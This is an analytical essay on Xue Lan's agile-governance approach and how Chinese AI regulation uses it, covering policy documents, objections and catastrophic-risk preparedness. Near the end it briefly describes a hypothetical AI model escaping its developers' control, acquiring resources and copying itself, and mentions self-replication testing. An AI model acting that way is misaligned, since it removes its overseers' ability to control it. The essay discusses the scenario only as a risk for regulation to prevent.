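# Xue Lan's agile governance and the regulation of AI in China

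## What agile governance means and how it entered Chinese AI policy

Agile governance (敏捷治理) is an approach to regulating technologies that change quickly. Regulators issue rules early, while their knowledge is still incomplete. They keep each rule narrow, work out the details with the companies it will apply to, and revise it as they gain experience. The term has been part of Chinese AI policy since June 2019, when an expert committee under the science ministry made it the last of eight principles for governing AI. Xue Lan, the leading Chinese advocate of agile governance, chairs that committee.

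Agile governance responds to what scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than governments can make rules for it. The problem predates AI. In *Agile Governance*, a 2026 podcast interview with Xue, Kuo gave the example of cars, which were on the roads before there were speed limits or driving licences. Xue replied that AI is a special case. Developers release new frontier models (the most capable ones) every few months or even weeks, and AI reaches into nearly all of daily and economic life, whereas biotechnology stays within certain sectors. On this view, a ministry that reviews all the evidence, consults experts and stakeholders and then drafts a complete regulation will end up with a rule for a technology that has already changed.

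Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and dean of its Schwarzman College. According to the college's profile *Xue Lan*, he also directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and chairs the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the Expert Committee). Kuo introduced him as one of the intellectual architects of agile governance in Chinese policymaking. The documents support this only in part, because the idea existed outside China first.

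### From software to public policy

The term "agile" comes from software development. In 2001 a group of programmers published the Manifesto for Agile Software Development to protest the habit of specifying a whole system in advance and delivering it years later. An agile team delivers a small working piece, watches how people use it and changes the next piece accordingly.

In 2015 a council of the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, proposed that governments work the same way. *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, by Mergenthale, Landale and Guthrie, reproduces the council's four preferences: outcomes over rules, responding to change over following a plan, participation over control, and self-organization over centralization. The second repeats the programmers' manifesto word for word. The council thought policy should advance through small changes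 that officials test and measure as they make them. The council's chair was Victoria Espinel, head of the software industry's trade association BSA, which is relevant because the preferences leave so much room to companies.

The Forum turned the proposal into a programme in January 2018. *How governance is changing in the 4IR* (Elmi and Davis, 2018) announced a global initiative to help policymakers react faster to new technology. The accompanying white paper, the World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018), gives the definition that later writers quote. It defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking", which acknowledges that governments are no longer the only ones making policy. A further sentence, which Mergenthale and colleagues also give, adds a continual readiness to embrace change and learn from it while contributing to "end-user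 value", a phrase taken almost unchanged from software development.

The summary in URENIO's *Agile Governance Reimagining Policy-making in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) mentions tools such as policy labs, where officials try out policies on a small scale, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Broekaert and Espinel (2018) argue in *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?* that policymakers can borrow from software by aiming at the policy goal instead of box-ticking compliance, changing course if they miss it, and consulting more widely. One of their examples is Rwanda, which worked with the Forum on drone rules that consider a drone's mission as well as its physical specifications.

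Even promoters of agile governance were unsure how well it worked. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), a handbook for regulators, said there was "too little evidence" to firmly recommend many of the techniques. It also said that predictable rules may become more important than flexible ones once innovation in a field slows.

Nothing on record shows that Xue took part in the Forum's work on agile governance. He is not on the 2015 council's membership list or among the speakers listed for the Forum's Davos session on the subject, *Agile Governance in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). The World Economic Forum's profile *Xue Lan* lists many of his posts, but no Forum council is among them. The 2020 handbook's acknowledgments name about thirty contributors, not including Xue, but they also credit a Global Future Council on Agile Governance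 without listing its members, so he may have been a member. His interview with Kuo took place at a Forum meeting in Dalian, eight years after the white paper, and is no evidence either way.

It is also unclear whether the Chinese committee took the term from the Forum. Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* traces the concept to the 2018 white paper, overlooking the 2015 council. The dates are consistent with borrowing, but no drafting record connects the committee's use of the term to the Forum.

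### The 2019 Principles

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up the Expert Committee in early 2019 to follow up on the national AI development plan of 2017. Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) dates this to February, while New America's *Translation* (2019) dates it to March. Five of the seven members came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the other two from the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition firm Megvii. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. Industry therefore had a say in the text from the beginning, which fits at least the spirit of the Forum's definition.

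The committee published its Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence (the 2019 Principles) on 17 June 2019. The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

The principles are advisory. The committee cannot make law, and its text contains no penalties and names no enforcing agency. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reports that experts called the document an instructive framework for scientists and lawmakers. The AGORA policy database's entry, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, rightly describes the principles as "aspirational", but its label "enacted by the Chinese central government" makes them sound weightier than they are.

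The wording of the eighth principle matters because so much later policy refers back to the phrase "agile governance". According to the first of its three sentences in the committee's Chinese text (2019), those who govern AI should respect the regularities of its development (规律, patterns in how a thing develops, as opposed to legal rules) and, while promoting innovative and orderly development, find and resolve possible risks 及时, "in good time". Apart from the heading, 及时 is the only word in the principle about speed, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) omits it.

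In the second sentence, the committee called for continually improving the technical means of governance, the management mechanisms and the governance system as a whole, and for applying the principles throughout the life cycle of AI products and services. In the third, it said researchers should keep studying and anticipating the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in ways that benefit humanity. The Forum's definition has no counterpart to this third sentence.

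The principle covers only part of the definition at the head of this section. It includes early detection of risk and steady improvement, but doesn't mention issuing partial rules before the evidence is complete or working them out with companies. Companies do appear in the seventh principle, on open collaboration, as one of several groups that should coordinate with each other.

No source credits Xue personally with the eighth principle. The day after publication, Zhang quoted another member, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, as saying something close to the full idea, that experts should work with legislators and entrepreneurs on timely rules that leave "room for exploration and growth". Xue's best-known article on the subject, written with Zhao Jing, sets out how emerging industries and their regulation develop together. It cannot be the source of the principle because it appeared in August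 2019, two months after the principles.

### Which Chinese documents bind anyone

Understanding the later uses of the term requires knowing how Chinese legal instruments rank. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee pass statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. Ministries and regulators, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issue departmental rules, which rank lower still.

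Most of China's binding rules on specific AI uses are departmental rules. These bind companies, but a ministry may not use them to add to anyone's duties without a basis in a statute or a State Council instrument. Where no statute or administrative regulation covers an offence, the only penalties they can set are warnings, official criticism and capped fines.

A technical standard sets out how to test, label or build a product. Some national standards are mandatory, but most are recommendations that gain force when a regulator or a contract refers to them. A statement of principles is not legally binding, but drafters borrow from it and officials read it as a signal of what their superiors want.

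### The term after 2019

None of the later policy documents that took up agile governance is a statute or a departmental rule, but they differ a good deal in their authority and in what they associate with the phrase.

The Expert Committee used the term again in September 2021, in the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which, like the 2019 Principles, are not binding. Under the heading "promote agile governance", the committee asked those who manage AI to recognise its potential and its limits, to keep improving governance mechanisms, and to avoid losing touch with reality or chasing quick results. The warning against haste is surprising in a section on agility. The emphasis is on healthy and sustainable development, with little about security.

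In March 2022 the term appeared in a higher-ranking document, when the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued opinions on strengthening the ethical governance of science and technology. The opinions cover medicine and the life sciences as well as AI, and list agile governance as one of five requirements. Officials are to watch for ethical risks, adjust governance methods and ethical norms "promptly and dynamically", and respond "quickly and flexibly" to the challenges that innovation brings. This is the official wording closest to the textbook meaning, because it explicitly calls for revising the norms. Such opinions are instructions to Party and government bodies and carry great political weight, but a regulator could not fine a company for breaching them.

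The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is a diplomatic proposal to other countries, and Hua describes it as a list of suggestions. It combines the call to "implement agile governance" with testing by level of risk and with classified and graded regulation (分类分级监管), which sorts AI uses by type and risk and applies different regulatory tools to each class. The purpose is to respond quickly and effectively.

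A year later, in September 2024, the national standards committee for cybersecurity published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in 2025. The framework is technical guidance, not a standard. One of its principles combines "risk-oriented" and "agile governance". The committee undertook to track how safety risks develop, adjust its countermeasures quickly and precisely, and respond promptly where a matter really needs government supervision. In May 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on national security that treats AI as one of the fields to protect. White papers explain policy but do not create duties.

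The use of the phrase "agile governance" therefore shifted somewhat towards security, but the eighth principle had covered risk from the start, including the risks of AI more advanced than any that existed in 2019. The phrase appeared alongside development in 2021, ethics in 2022, and risk levels and safety measures in 2023 and 2024. At a Beijing forum in March 2026, summarised in the China Development Research Foundation's *AI Governance* (2026), the former vice-minister of science and technology Li Meng argued that AI must never acquire the ability to escape human control, and named agile governance among the things this would require. Li had retired from office, and his speech doesn't commit the government to anything.

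Agile governance has consistently meant that authorities should notice risks early and keep adjusting. The official wording on agile governance never included partnership with companies, which is central to the Forum's definition and to Xue's account in the Kuo interview. Chinese documents do call for many parties to take part in governance, but not in their passages on agile governance.

The most recent step shifts back towards development. Huang and Qin (2026), in *A Study on New Regulatory Approaches Adapting to the Development of New Business Formats*, report that the March 2026 outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan is the first to propose sandbox supervision and trigger-based supervision, both for emerging industries. The outline's wording is to "explore" these methods. The legislature approves the outline, which guides government departments but places no direct obligations on firms.

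Sandboxes were already among the tools in the Forum's white paper. Huang and Qin, who write about electric vehicles, describe a sandbox in which regulators let companies try an unproven technology, such as advanced automated driving, with a fixed area, number of vehicles and duration, while officials collect data and improve the rules. Trigger-based supervision suits products that are already widespread. Regulators set thresholds in advance for measures such as accident rates, complaints or defects, and intervene only when a company crosses one. They start with a warning, then order the company to correct the fault, and finally impose a recall or a penalty. The two scholars devised these details, which go further than the plan itself, and they caution that what applies to cars may not apply to AI.

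## Xue Lan's case for agile governance

In their August 2019 article, Xue and Zhao Jing argued that no regulator can write complete rules for a new industry in advance, because the path of its technology, its risks and its benefits are all uncertain. Xue and an international group of researchers cited the article, under the English title *Toward agile governance*, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023).

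Each kind of uncertainty makes a different part of a rule hard to write. If officials don't know where the technology is heading, they can't define the product they are regulating. If they don't know the risks, they can't say what a company must prevent, and if they don't know the benefits, they can't tell what people would lose under a ban. Regulators can draw on decades of accident records for an established product such as lifts, but a new product has no such records, and waiting for them only helps if the product stays much the same while they accumulate.

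Xue and Zhao therefore proposed changing the principles regulators follow, their relationship with companies and the tools they use. Xue's recent descriptions of agile governance have the same three parts. He described them on 30 April 2026 at a Capitol Hill panel convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, and again that June in his interview with Kuo at the World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian. His most concise version is in the panel transcript, which his institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, published as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

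### Speed, partnership and light penalties

The change of principle is to accept incomplete rules in return for speed. Xue told Kuo that this means a change of mindset for public policy scholars like himself. At the panel he said that regulators should act quickly even if "some holes here and there" remain, because they can update the rule later. The approach depends on those updates, since a hasty rule that nobody revises starts out worse than a slow one and becomes just as outdated.

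On relationships, Xue wants governments and companies to stop playing "cat and mouse" and deal with AI's risks together. The usual reason for cooperating is that a company knows its product better than any official does, and will hide what it knows if every disclosure can lead to a fine. Jia, Zhao and Fu (2023), two of whom have each written with Xue, offer a stronger reason in *Dealing with Challenges of Uncertainty*. They describe "shared ignorance" as one of the basic problems in governing algorithms. If developers don't know how their systems will turn out either, no inspection can get the answer from them, and the two sides have to find it out together.

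Jia and colleagues name vague goals and dependence on relationships as further difficulties. Goals are clearly vague in their case on the fairness of algorithms that assess the risk of crime, because people disagree about what a fair assessment would be. Their other cases are synthetic media and algorithms that recommend content. From these cases they draw remedies such as joint learning, peer review, and repeated rounds of feedback and revision. They present agile governance as a "third road" between letting companies regulate themselves and having the state supervise them.

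Xue thinks regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge, such as a warning, may work, unless there is "clear danger to public interests". Light penalties also make the rest of his approach easier to sustain. If officials severely punish a company for breaching a rule they themselves call unfinished, the company has a fair complaint and is unlikely to tell them about its next problem.

### How agile governance differs from deregulation

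Kuo asked Xue how agile governance differed from light-touch regulation or deregulation. Xue agreed that "agile" and "governance" make an odd pair, since one suggests speed and the other a slow official process. He answered that the state should still govern, but by a different method from the traditional official one.

Agile governance differs from deregulation most clearly in its timing. Deregulators remove rules or hold off on making them, whereas Xue wants regulators to act sooner than usual, with narrower rules that are easier to change. A company with a new product could therefore have more duties in its first months under agile governance than under the conventional process, which produces no specific rules until it ends.

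The line is harder to draw on enforcement, because a warning differs from inaction only if the company expects a harsher response to follow. The exception for clear danger is therefore important, but Xue did not tell the panel how clear the danger must be or who decides.

Xue did describe other laws that back up the quick rules. He said China never tried to build a complete system all at once and has been "learning by doing", which he called adaptive governance. In his account, general principles came first, then broad statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and then regulations responding to particular advances such as large language models. Companies also made voluntary commitments. This order is slightly simplified, since the Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016 and the Principles from 2019. But the layers do help his case, because a general statute on personal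 data may cover a gap in a quickly written rule on chatbots.

### Sorting AI uses into classes

Xue, Jia and Zhao wrote in *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that agility had become an agreed aim of AI governance, but that regulators lacked systematic guidance on how to achieve it.

Xue and his co-authors think regulatory agencies are inherently weak at overcoming institutional tensions and coping with uncertainty because they follow a bureaucratic logic. A bureaucracy divides work among offices with fixed remits, and its officials apply written rules to cases. This keeps decisions consistent and lets superiors check them, but when a product fits no office's remit and no written category, nobody is clearly responsible for it.

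The proposed remedy is classification, and Xue and colleagues note that reformers had already turned to it in practice. Sorting products into classes suits a bureaucracy, which is good at applying categories. It also lets officials treat a translation app differently from a surgical robot without arguing every case from scratch.

To build their scheme, Xue and colleagues compared how business and technology develop in several fields of AI and reviewed international experience of governing them. From this they derived dimensions for classifying risks and a matching "full-spectrum" toolbox of policies. A regulator classifies an industry by its characteristics, then picks a combination of tools from the part of the toolbox for that class. Starting with the industry suits the 2019 premise because officials can often see how a business works before they know what harm it does.

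Chinese policymakers call this kind of approach classified and graded regulation. One official version, the AI Safety Governance Framework, assesses risks by application scenario, scale and level of intelligence, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). These are the standards committee's dimensions, and Xue's may differ.

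Zhang and colleagues call agile governance the dominant framework in Chinese academic work on AI governance. They also credit the March 2024 article, which has more than 80 citations, with setting out the intellectual foundation of classified and graded regulation. The article may well have given officials a rationale, but they already had the idea, since the Global AI Governance Initiative had called for this kind of regulation five months earlier.

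### An illustration: a medical-advice chatbot

The following invented example compares the two approaches on the same product. A company launches a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms, suggests what might be wrong and says whether they should see a doctor. In the sixth month, the company adds a feature that reads photographs of rashes and moles. In the tenth month, hospitals notice that the chatbot has told several people with chest pain to rest at home.

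Under conventional rule-making, the regulator knows at launch only what the company has published, mostly scores on medical exam questions, so it commissions a study of how good the advice is in practice. By the sixth month it has solid data, but only on the version without photographs. Widening the study to include photographs would take more time, so the regulator carries on without them. When the chest-pain reports arrive, it is consulting doctors, patient groups and companies on a draft, and it adds a section on emergencies.

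The rule takes effect after two years. It is based on good evidence, patients have had a say in it, and companies know what it requires. But no rule specific to medical chatbots applied during those two years, and the new one doesn't cover photographs, which by then many people send to the chatbots.

An agile regulator knows just as little when the chatbot launches, but it acts anyway. It first classifies the chatbot as health advice to the public, which is riskier than a fitness app and less risky than software that prescribes drugs. Within two months it issues a short provisional rule for that class. Companies must register their chatbots, tell users that they are not talking to a doctor, report serious harm, and give notice before adding major features. Officials and the company's engineers also start testing the chatbot together on cases written by doctors.

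When the company notifies the regulator of the photograph feature, the regulator asks for tests on a range of skin tones and limits the first release to a few cities. The chest-pain reports reach the regulator within days, because companies must pass them on. The regulator warns the company, which corrects the fault within a week. The regulator then revises the rule so that every company in the class has to test its chatbot on emergencies. If the company had concealed the reports or left the fault uncorrected, the danger to the public would have been clear, and the regulator would have suspended the service.

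This route has its own risks. The first version of the rule didn't require tests on emergencies, so people with chest pain got bad advice from a product the regulator had apparently dealt with. Registration may have made them trust it more. The regulator relies on the company for data and much of its expertise, and may come to see the product as the company does. Patient groups had little time to comment, and small competitors have to keep up with every revision. If the officials in charge move on to other work, the provisional rule could stay unchanged for years.

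People may therefore be harmed while they wait for a conventional rule, or by problems that a weak rule under agile governance fails to prevent. Which is worse depends largely on how soon problems are noticed and whether the damage can be undone. Bad advice about a rash usually becomes obvious within weeks. But if the chatbot reassures people who have an early cancer, the pattern might take years to show, and a revised rule would come too late to help them.

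The agile regulator's quick steps also do not settle who is liable if one of the people with chest pain dies. A warning to the company does not compensate anyone, and the company could blame the user for ignoring the notice that the chatbot is not a doctor.

### Roads, licences and insurance

In a speech published on 30 July 2026 in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) argued against technological determinism, here the belief that social benefits will follow automatically as models improve. In his view, successful large-scale adoption of AI is still the exception outside a few sectors. He recalled reports from several years ago that AI could interpret medical images more accurately than physicians, but said it remains hard to settle who takes ultimate responsibility when lives are at stake.

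Xue mainly compares AI with the car. For the first decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were a novelty for the rich. They came into general use between about 1910 and 1945, partly because Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300. But governments also built roads suited to cars. Petrol stations, loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws followed. After the Second World War, the car in turn reshaped society through suburbs, shopping malls and dependence on imported oil. Xue suggested that today's large language models may be comparable to the engines of early cars.

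In Xue's view, AI now needs a sociotechnical system, in which the technology and the social arrangements around it develop together. The system includes physical infrastructure such as chips, data centres and electricity, and also organisations and culture, such as redesigned workflows, public trust and education about AI. Between these he puts institutions, including rules on the ownership and circulation of data, liability when a system fails, auditing and certification, and regulatory sandboxes. He wants these institutions to turn values such as fairness and transparency into measurable and enforceable technical requirements.

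The speech adds a reason for companies to want rules. Kuo had used the car as an example of technology developing faster than its rules. In Xue's history, licences and traffic laws also helped make cars usable by ordinary people. A hospital may refuse to use an accurate diagnostic system until it knows who is liable for the errors, so a liability rule can speed up adoption.

But some of these institutions are hard to reconcile with quick, provisional rule-making. Insurers set prices expecting liability rules to last, and a safety certificate loses much of its value if the standard behind it changes every few months. Xue lists "dynamic governance mechanisms" alongside liability and certification without saying which arrangements should stay flexible and which should become fixed. Liability rules can hardly wait until the technology stops changing, because hospitals need them now.

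One of Xue's own examples involves a different obstacle, opposition from workers. On a research trip to the United States a few years ago, he and his colleagues heard from officials of the California Public Utilities Commission that self-driving vehicles were technically ready and particularly well suited to long-haul trucking. The officials still didn't expect quick adoption, because the truck drivers' unions strongly opposed it. Better insurance or certification would hardly satisfy drivers worried about their jobs. They would need a settlement with the companies, but the partnership Xue described at the Capitol Hill panel was only between companies and the government.

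## Three objections to agile governance and the replies

Most critics of agile governance write about how China regulates technology in general, and few criticize Xue's theory directly. The Chinese legal scholars who want an AI statute are debating what the legislature should do next. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wanted to explain why the Chinese state treated its internet companies so leniently and then so harshly. James Zhang and colleagues come closest to Xue, because they work within the Chinese framework and propose an addition to it. These arguments count against Xue only where his theory shares the faults these critics find in Chinese practice.

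### Narrow rules lack the authority of a statute

A rule that a regulator issues quickly can bind a company and still give little help to someone who sues it. The Interim Measures, which have governed generative AI services since August 2023, require providers to respect intellectual property, but they are departmental rules. The Hangzhou lawyer Zeng Lin explains the consequence in Zhong's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). If a novelist sues an AI company for training a model on her books, a court may cite the Measures when deciding how careful the company should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for finding that it infringed copyright.

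Supporters of a comprehensive AI law also want more coherence. Zhong describes a "governance gap" that opens when each ministry regulates its own field while AI's risks spread across several. Companies, by contrast, complain that rules overlap. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars at Zhejiang University published a draft law in October 2026 that responds partly to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. These complaints are awkward for Xue, who wants regulation to be light, because several narrow rules can each be light and still add up to a heavy load.

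Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* summarises two earlier drafts by scholars that go further in creating new institutions. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a dedicated AI regulator, licences for high-risk activities, and separate duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law proposed closer control of advanced systems and fuller rules on liability. Neither draft has legal force. Shi Jianzhong, a vice president of that university and a government adviser, renewed the call for legislation in December 2025, as MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports.

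Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the same academy, defends writing rules for individual sectors first. He told Legal Daily in July 2026 that AI's uses differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Narrow rules can be precise, and court cases, local laws and pilot schemes meanwhile provide experience for a later statute. Zhi would delay that statute until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work.

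Lawmakers may never meet the first of those conditions. If Xue is right that nobody can foresee how the technology will develop, waiting to understand it could postpone the law indefinitely. Zhi also concedes much of the case for a statute. He wants algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessments written into higher-ranking law, which would give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

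Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, takes a middle position in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). She praises "small, fast and targeted" rules but describes them as part of a transition to a higher-level legal framework. In her account, each rule builds on earlier ones, and regulators are in effect testing parts of a fuller law before it is drafted. The word "interim" in the title of the Interim Measures leaves room for that law.

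Courts have filled some of the gaps in the meantime. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes, which Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained to CCTV News. Under the opinion, anyone who makes a digital double of a real person needs that person's permission. After an accident involving driver assistance, the driver, manufacturer and seller pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine the shares. The court drew on the Civil Code, which shows that a general statute can settle some questions of liability without an AI law, though it cannot create a regulator or a licensing system.

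The two sides therefore disagree more about how much a statute should specify than about whether to have one. Dai Xin of Peking University told Legal Daily that the law should concentrate on a framework that sets out which social values the industry must attend to, who decides which matters, and by what procedure. Such a law could give quickly made rules a firm legal basis without going out of date with each new model. A detailed list of licensed activities would go out of date much faster. The objection succeeds against a system made up only of departmental rules. But Xue's account already includes broad statutes on data and cybersecurity, so he could accept Dai's framework law without giving up much.

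### The state of the legislation in late 2026

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) predicted that China would keep issuing targeted rules while preparing a "capstone" national AI law. China did issue more targeted rules, but it had not enacted the law as of November 2026.

The State Council and the legislature, the National People's Congress Standing Committee, published their annual plans on the same day in May 2026. The State Council's plan, as Legal Daily quotes it, called for accelerating comprehensive legislation on the healthy development of AI. Under the Standing Committee's plan, however, the relevant bodies are to carry out research and drafting, with review to follow "as circumstances permit". The law is therefore a preparatory project, with no date set for a vote.

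On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Liu Taizong, a senior prosecutor, also said prosecutors would help advance the law, according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026). Two days later the Standing Committee ended a session in which it adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

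Wang also promised further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The planners evidently expect regulators to keep making narrow rules under a comprehensive law.

### Speed without checks can produce abrupt swings

In late October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech criticising China's financial regulation. Soon afterwards the authorities made Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, cancel what would have been the world's largest share offering, 48 hours before trading was to begin. The antitrust authority later fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan a total of $3.3 billion. In July 2021 the CAC opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York. Officials had tolerated these companies' conduct for years.

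Angela Huyue Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, explains the reversal with her HAPPY model, named after hierarchy, adaptability, parochialism, pliancy and yelp. Power runs through a hierarchy. The leaders at the top can adapt quickly, but they are generalists and short of information. Regulators are parochial, competing with other agencies and avoiding initiatives that might be missteps. Companies are pliant, following new rules while lobbying behind the scenes. The public has to "yelp" to be heard, because censorship leaves people few ways to complain.

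These features lead regulators to act late and then overreact. While the leaders promote an industry, regulators avoid enforcement that might slow its growth and pass little bad news upwards. Problems accumulate until public anger threatens social stability. The leaders then intervene, and every agency hurries to show that it is acting. With no strong courts to restrain them, officials may punish too much or abuse their powers. In HKU Bulletin's *China's Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022), Zhang says the five features together "tend to favour agility over stability". She sees the same pattern in Wuhan, where local officials ignored doctors' early warnings about COVID-19 before the central government responded forcefully.

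Zhang uses "agility" to mean the speed with which the state can reverse itself, whereas Xue uses it to mean frequent small adjustments. She thinks the crackdown, despite the harm it did, strengthened regulators, improved the bargaining position of merchants and drivers, and restored some of the balance between innovation and regulation.

In his interview with Xue, Kuo described the crackdown as either a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". Judged by Xue's own three elements, it was neither, because the regulators hadn't been practising agile governance. They should have issued modest rules years earlier, warned the companies and tightened the rules as problems appeared. Officials resort to heavy fines and surprise investigations after missing those chances. On this reading, Zhang describes the problem that Xue's agile governance is meant to solve.

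Zhang's explanation of why the regulators missed their chances weakens this reply. They knew more about the platforms than the leaders did, but had little reason to act on what they knew while the leaders wanted growth. The leaders now favour AI in a similar way. According to Xinhua, a State Council meeting in June 2026 called for faster commercial use of AI, although it also called for a "dynamically adaptive" system of safety supervision. Angela Zhang (2024) argues that lenient AI regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but could leave regulators so far behind that accidents or even disasters follow. Xue's proposed partnership with companies might make this worse by giving lobbyists easier access.

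Zhang Linghan identifies a series of separate AI rules since 2022, each addressing a particular concern. This is some evidence that China adjusts its rules steadily, rather than staying silent for a long time and then launching a campaign. But she observes that the Interim Measures focus on information content and leave room for the models themselves to develop. Chinese leaders care about controlling content whether or not they are promoting AI, so quick action on content is only weak evidence that regulators would act when safety conflicts with growth.

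Xue and Angela Zhang disagree about why officials are slow to act. Xue's change of mindset could help a great deal if officials delay because they believe a rule must be complete. But if they delay because early action is bad for their careers, a better method of writing rules will not change much unless someone outside their agency can press it to act or stop it when it goes too far.

### Can the approach work elsewhere?

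Courts and legislatures apply that outside pressure in many countries, but they also make it harder to issue rules quickly. Kuo wondered whether other countries can adopt agile governance or whether it is too deeply rooted in China's system. An agency in a liberal democracy usually needs a statute to authorize a rule, has to consult before issuing it, and may have to defend its evidence to a judge. Xue tolerates gaps in rules, but a company's lawyers could exploit them before the agency fixes them.

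Chinese advocates of sharing the country's experience describe something more modest than transplanting the whole approach. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's public policy school, outlined two routes at a Shanghai forum in July 2026, according to *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (Fu, 2026) in the state-run China Economic Net. Governments drafting their own rules can borrow selectively from China's, or countries can write frameworks together for problems that none can handle alone. The instruments offered at the forum included certificates for companies' AI management, machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, and vehicle testing that leaves records for establishing responsibility after an accident.

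A foreign government could adopt any of these through an ordinary, slow legislative process, so their spread would not show that other countries can adopt agile rule-making itself. Fu also mentions practical obstacles. For example, foreign regulators may not trust Chinese test reports.

Better evidence comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes ways to meet them. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a provider may follow the Code or show by other means that it complies. The legislature has set the duties, and the technical details are in the Code, which is easier to revise. This is closer to Dai's framework law than to a regulator acting first and finding authority later. It suggests that countries with strong courts can use revisable rules if a statute authorises them first, but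 this gives up some of the early speed Xue wants.

### Visible harm may come too late

Several experts whom Zhong interviewed raised the Collingridge dilemma, a problem from the philosophy of technology. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can see its risks, but by the time the risks are clear it has spread and become expensive to change. Agile governance offers a way out only where mistakes can be corrected later.

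Zhang Linghan sees Chinese regulation's focus on "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios" as a strength. For anyone worried about catastrophe, it is a weakness, because a regulator can learn from a hundred misleading chatbots but may not get a second chance after an AI system has helped someone release a dangerous pathogen.

Zhang, of Tsinghua, and colleagues examined how far Chinese rules prepare for AI catastrophes, which they define as events causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They discuss two main ways one could happen. A model could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or it could escape its developers' control, acquire resources and copy itself.

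China's existing rules already require some precautions before accidents happen. Providers of public services that could sway opinion must pass a security assessment before launch, and a 2025 national standard lists 31 risks to assess. But those risks concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the measures mainly address content and security harms rather than catastrophes, and that preparation during research and development remains underdeveloped. When risks are assessed matters as much as which risks are assessed, because a model could escape control inside a laboratory before any public launch.

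They propose that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make the developers of the most capable models maintain frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets a threshold for each, and commits in advance to what it will do if a model crosses one. For example, it might promise to test at fixed intervals whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that can until its safeguards pass a further test.

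Chinese emergency law divides the handling of disasters into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Frontier safety policies would strengthen the first two. Zhang and colleagues compare the policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The policies are triggered by test results, which can arrive before anyone is hurt, whereas Huang and Qin's trigger-based supervision uses accident rates and complaints.

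Parts of this already exist in China as voluntary measures. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had promised in December 2024 to assess safety before making models public. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills but hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't tell what it found or whether the tests were demanding. A legal duty to maintain a policy would help less if companies could still choose easy thresholds and withhold test results.

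### Does Xue's concern about loss of control fit his theory?

Chinese authorities have begun to treat severe AI risk as a subject of its own. The AI Safety Governance Framework already covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and its 2025 revision added "prevent loss of control" as a principle of governance. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. These documents rebut the charge that China has overlooked catastrophic risk, but they do less to address the complaint about missing safeguards, because the Framework is not binding and a principle doesn't specify when a company should stop training a model.

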